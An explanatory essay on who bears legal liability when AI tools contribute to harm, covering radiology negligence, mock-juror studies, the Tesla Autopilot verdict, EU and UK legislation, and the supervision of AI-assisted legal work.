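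The hospital would normally pay for an employed radiologist's negligence. An NHS trust also owes its patients a "non-delegable" duty, which means it can delegate a task but remains responsible for whether it is done carefully. Clyde & Co concludes that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective. This seems sensible, because the trust chose the tool, trained the staff and decided how much time they had to check the results, none of which a patient could have done.

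A claim against the software maker is harder. The patient could argue that the maker designed or tested the software carelessly, but Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) warns that the claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could not easily have predicted the fault. Manufacturers also try to leave responsibility with the user. Nash and colleagues report that the instructions for radiology software typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every resulting decision, but find it difficult to see how that could apply to software that produces reports on its own. The taskforce similarly thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input.

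Under product liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written with physical goods in mind. According to Clyde & Co, a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot that a doctor uses might not. A software maker could therefore face a claim if its program comes inside a scanner, but not if a hospital downloads the same program. This distinction does not depend on who could have prevented the harm. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the definition of a product and expects to consult the public later in 2026.

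Some patients may get no compensation. If the radiologist reasonably relied on a good system that happened to be wrong, she was not negligent, and the hospital will argue that it wasn't either. If the software also falls outside the 1987 Act, the patient has no obvious way to claim. Insurance doesn't solve this, because it normally covers only what the insured party is liable for, as Doctronic's policy does.

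### Proving the cause and dividing the bill

The patient must also prove that the mistake caused his damage. If he would probably have suffered the same damage without t-PA, his claim fails under the ordinary test, however careless the radiologist was. A court may sometimes accept instead that the mistake materially contributed to the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expanded its discussion of this approach after a public consultation.

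AI makes causation harder to prove. A patient who claims that the hospital should have used the software properly may have to show what the software would have displayed with proper use, and its maker may have updated it since. Deka Chambers notes that evidence may also be missing because nobody collected it or because the system's workings are opaque. In *Keefe* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's failings have left a gap in the evidence. A hospital therefore has a strong reason to record which version of the software it used and what the radiologist saw.

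Suppose a patient's losses are £5 million, and a court holds both the hospital and the software maker liable, with 70% of the responsibility on the hospital. The patient can collect the full £5 million from either one, which protects the patient if the other can't pay. If the hospital pays it all, it can recover £1.5 million from the maker under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, or a different amount if their contract sets one.

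Contracts can leave one party paying for another's mistake. A&O Shearman describes application developers and the organisations that use their products as a "squeezed middle". For example, a company that builds a radiology tool on another firm's AI model may have to compensate the hospital but recover nothing from the model's developer. The taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. Sparing the developer is fair if the fault lay in how the tool adapted the model, but less fair if the model itself was faulty and only its developer could have fixed it.

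### What mock jurors thought of the same mistake

English judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury, but in the United States juries often decide them. A US team led by Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, has tested how ordinary people judge radiologists who work with AI.

The first study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes how 1,334 adults read about radiologists being sued. In one case the radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in another a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

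| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist fared worst when AI had caught the bleed she missed. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is always right, and that they sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

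The effect of error rates could reflect sympathy, but it could also reflect reasoning about how hard the bleed was to see. If software rarely misses a bleed and still missed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see, which is a good argument for the radiologist. If the software often misses bleeds, its failure is weak evidence about her performance. Jurors who hear an error rate should therefore also hear what it implies, or they may treat any figure as an excuse.

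The second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used only the brain bleed. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 282 participants each read one of two versions. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. She read the scan only after seeing the AI's result in the single-read version, and both before and after seeing it in the double-read version.

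Of the 142 participants in the single-read group, 106 (about 75%) found that the radiologist had not met her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-read group. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier study for a radiologist who had no AI, so reading the scan before consulting the AI seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single read, but the study's figures give about 41%.

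In the double-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either difference may have led participants to judge her more favorably. A third version in which she read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result would help separate the two effects.

Both studies also differ greatly from a trial. Participants in the second study read a short description online and a brief definition of the duty of care, but heard no expert witnesses or lawyers. Both studies measured individual opinions, whereas a jury has to discuss the case and agree. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double read would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, although lawyers deciding what to offer will still try to guess what a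 jury would do.

### Whether these incentives improve care

In the double-read version of the second study, the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage, but fewer participants blamed the radiologist. That can be fair, because negligence depends on how careful she was, not only on the outcome. But it would be a poor incentive if reading a scan first made doctors look careful without making them more accurate.

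According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and his colleagues argue that reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result should help, because a radiologist who reads the scan first is less likely to be swayed by the software. They presume that accuracy would rise and acknowledge that a second read may take longer. Research on doctors who answer before seeing the AI's answer gives this argument only weak support, since they still often abandon correct diagnoses. A radiologist could also glance at the scan, record "no bleeding" and wait for the software, which would leave two readings in the file but only one real opinion.

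A hospital could check for this by planting known abnormalities among the scans and counting how many of them radiologists find before seeing the AI's result. If double reading catches more of these abnormalities, mock jurors were right to give it credit.

Another worry from the first study is that radiologists may learn to agree with the software even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects patients to face unnecessary tests, follow-up appointments and higher costs as a result.

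In an invented example, software flags 100 scans for a bleed, but only 20 show one. A radiologist correctly dismisses 76 of the 80 false alarms but also dismisses two real bleeds. If fear of a lawsuit stops her from dismissing any, she catches those two bleeds. But the 76 patients without a bleed then face a delay or go without t-PA, which works only in the first hours after a stroke. Few of them could sue successfully, because t-PA doesn't help everyone and each patient would have to prove that it would probably have helped them. She would therefore be held liable far more often for a missed bleed than for withheld or delayed treatment.

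Written records have a similar weakness. Clyde & Co recommends that doctors who use a chatbot record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Writing this before deciding may help a doctor notice a flaw in her reasoning, but writing it afterwards to protect herself takes time from her next patient.

### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

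A jury has divided responsibility between a driver and the company whose automation he was using. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

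In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to CBT News, McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Dividing the fault makes sense because both McGee and Tesla could have prevented the crash. McGee could have left the phone on the floor, and Tesla could have designed the system to cope better with a driver who looks away. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. It has also said that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

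Under Florida's rule, unlike the English one in the brain bleed example, Tesla has to pay only its own share of the compensation. If McGee had been unable to pay, the victims would have lost most of their compensation. Punitive damages aren't divided by fault, so a company with a third of the fault could face a total bill of about $243 million.

Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed, so the verdict could still change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

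The Chamber, which represents American businesses, objects that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. If the court accepted this objection, a company could defend itself by showing that its rivals had left out the same safeguard, even if adding it would have been easy. But without some limit, a jury could find a car defective for lacking almost any feature that might have helped.

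The punitive damages have drawn objections too. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis, since the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That argument is incomplete, because a company can behave very badly and still cause less than half of the harm. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, as a fallback, they want punitive damages capped at three times the compensation. That would cut them to about $128 million.

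### Laws that change who answers

Some legislatures have decided not to leave the question entirely to courts. Their laws take very different approaches:

| Law | Main rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI must allow effective human oversight, and organisations that use it must assign competent people to the job | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval |
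| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective software pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The person in the driving seat is not guilty of driving offences while an authorised car drives itself | Passed in 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |

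In July 2026, an amending law postponed the dates on which the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI begin to apply, The National Law Review reported that month. Once they apply, a maker will have to design high-risk software so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The maker will also have to help that person stay aware of automation bias. An organisation that uses the software will have to give the person the necessary training and authority.

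These duties fall on organisations that can improve the oversight. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review and does not require a hospital to test how many errors its reviewers catch. It works mainly through regulators and fines, so an injured patient has to seek compensation by other means. It also covers little legal work. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not a law firm's drafting tool.

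The Product Liability Directive would do more for the patient with the brain bleed if he lived in the EU. It treats all software as a product, without English law's odd distinction between software built into a scanner and software that is downloaded. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the software was defective if the software broke a mandatory safety rule, or if the patient shows that a defect was likely but the software's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

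The maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the radiologist was careless too, although it may be able to recover part of the money from her hospital under national law. This puts liability on the party that can correct the software for every hospital at once. The patient still has to show a defect, and a missed bleed may not be enough, because even good software misses some. A lawyer's client gains little from the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. If he loses his case because of an invented citation, he would have to sue the law firm for negligence.

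California's AB 316 is narrower. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in their defense that it acted by itself. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. In the brain bleed case, the hospital and the software maker could each blame the other, and both could blame the radiologist, so the law does not ensure that the right person pays.

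Britain's Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to matching liability with control. The government must authorise a car as able to drive itself safely. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a company, usually the manufacturer, answers to the regulator instead. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer compensates victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Utah gives a doctor similar protection by promising not to discipline her over a renewal she never saw, but without specifying who is responsible instead.

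The immunity ends if the car prompts the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. If regulators set that time too short, the person will be responsible for a car they can't yet control, much like the people in Elish's moral crumple zones. The Act also wouldn't have protected McGee or the safety driver in Tempe, because neither car had been authorised to drive itself and both drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

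### What a solicitor can delegate in England

English litigation saw a similar argument over whether the person who does the work or the person who directs it is responsible. In *Mazur*, a law firm hired a second firm to recover unpaid fees from former clients. The second firm's head of commercial litigation signed the claim although he had no practising certificate, the annual licence that a solicitor needs. The former clients objected and eventually won in the High Court in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Confirms Unauthorised Individuals Can Lawfully Perform Tasks*. The judge held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in litigation but not conduct it themselves, even under supervision.

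Doing so without authorisation can be a crime, so the ruling alarmed firms that rely on paralegals for many small claims. The Court of Appeal overturned it on 31 March 2026. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* explains that the judges distinguished two parts of the phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation". Conducting litigation means performing tasks such as issuing a claim, while carrying it on means directing those tasks and taking responsibility for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore perform the tasks as long as a solicitor or another authorised person remains responsible and supervises properly.

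How closely a solicitor must supervise depends on the work. Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Overturns Ruling In CILEX And Others v Mazur* quotes the court as expecting "approval required before things are done" for some tasks and less control for routine ones. General instructions, regular oversight and periodic sampling may be enough for standard debt claims. The court rejected the Law Society's argument that a solicitor must always approve each step beforehand.

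The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Effective supervision*, updated on 12 June, allows a supervisor to check only a small sample of low-risk, standardised work, but the sample should include work that the employee has not asked the supervisor to look at. Employees tend to ask about cases they already find difficult, and a mistake may be in one that looked easy.

In a fictional example in the guidance, six paralegals advise buyers of new homes using a detailed template. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise that they should read the leases too. Their supervising partner looks at their work only when they ask her a question, so the mistake continues for more than five years. A tribunal fines the firm £15,000. Fining the firm is reasonable, because a partner who had compared a few letters with the leases would probably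 have found the mistake.

It is less clear how *Mazur* applies to software, and the appeal did not settle the question. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur* reported that, before the appeal, the Law Society warned that nobody could be certain whether AI may take decisions that would count as conducting litigation if a person took them. Garfield Law, whose software drafts debt claims, was not worried, because it thought the technology was not conducting litigation.

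The new guidance requires "appropriate human review" of work that AI helps to produce, and an authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility. It doesn't specify whether checking a sample would be enough for a routine debt claim, as it may be when a paralegal does the work. If the SRA accepted sampling, a firm like Garfield could send out some documents unread. The solicitor would still be responsible for all of them, and she could prevent many errors by limiting what the software handles and checking enough of its output. But there is a limit to how much work one solicitor can supervise. In another SRA example, reported by Legal Futures, a solicitor with her own cases reviews the work of ten paralegals only every few months, which the regulator would not regard as effective supervision. Software could produce far more documents than ten paralegals.

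Even applications that look simple can need close checking. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026) describes *Cork v Smith*, which began with a type of insolvency application that courts almost always decide without a hearing. A junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons used AI to research a point of law, and the AI invented the text of a rule. Two of the firm's letters to the court then included misleading statements, so the judge called a hearing. Anyone at the firm could have prevented this by looking up the rule before the letters went out.
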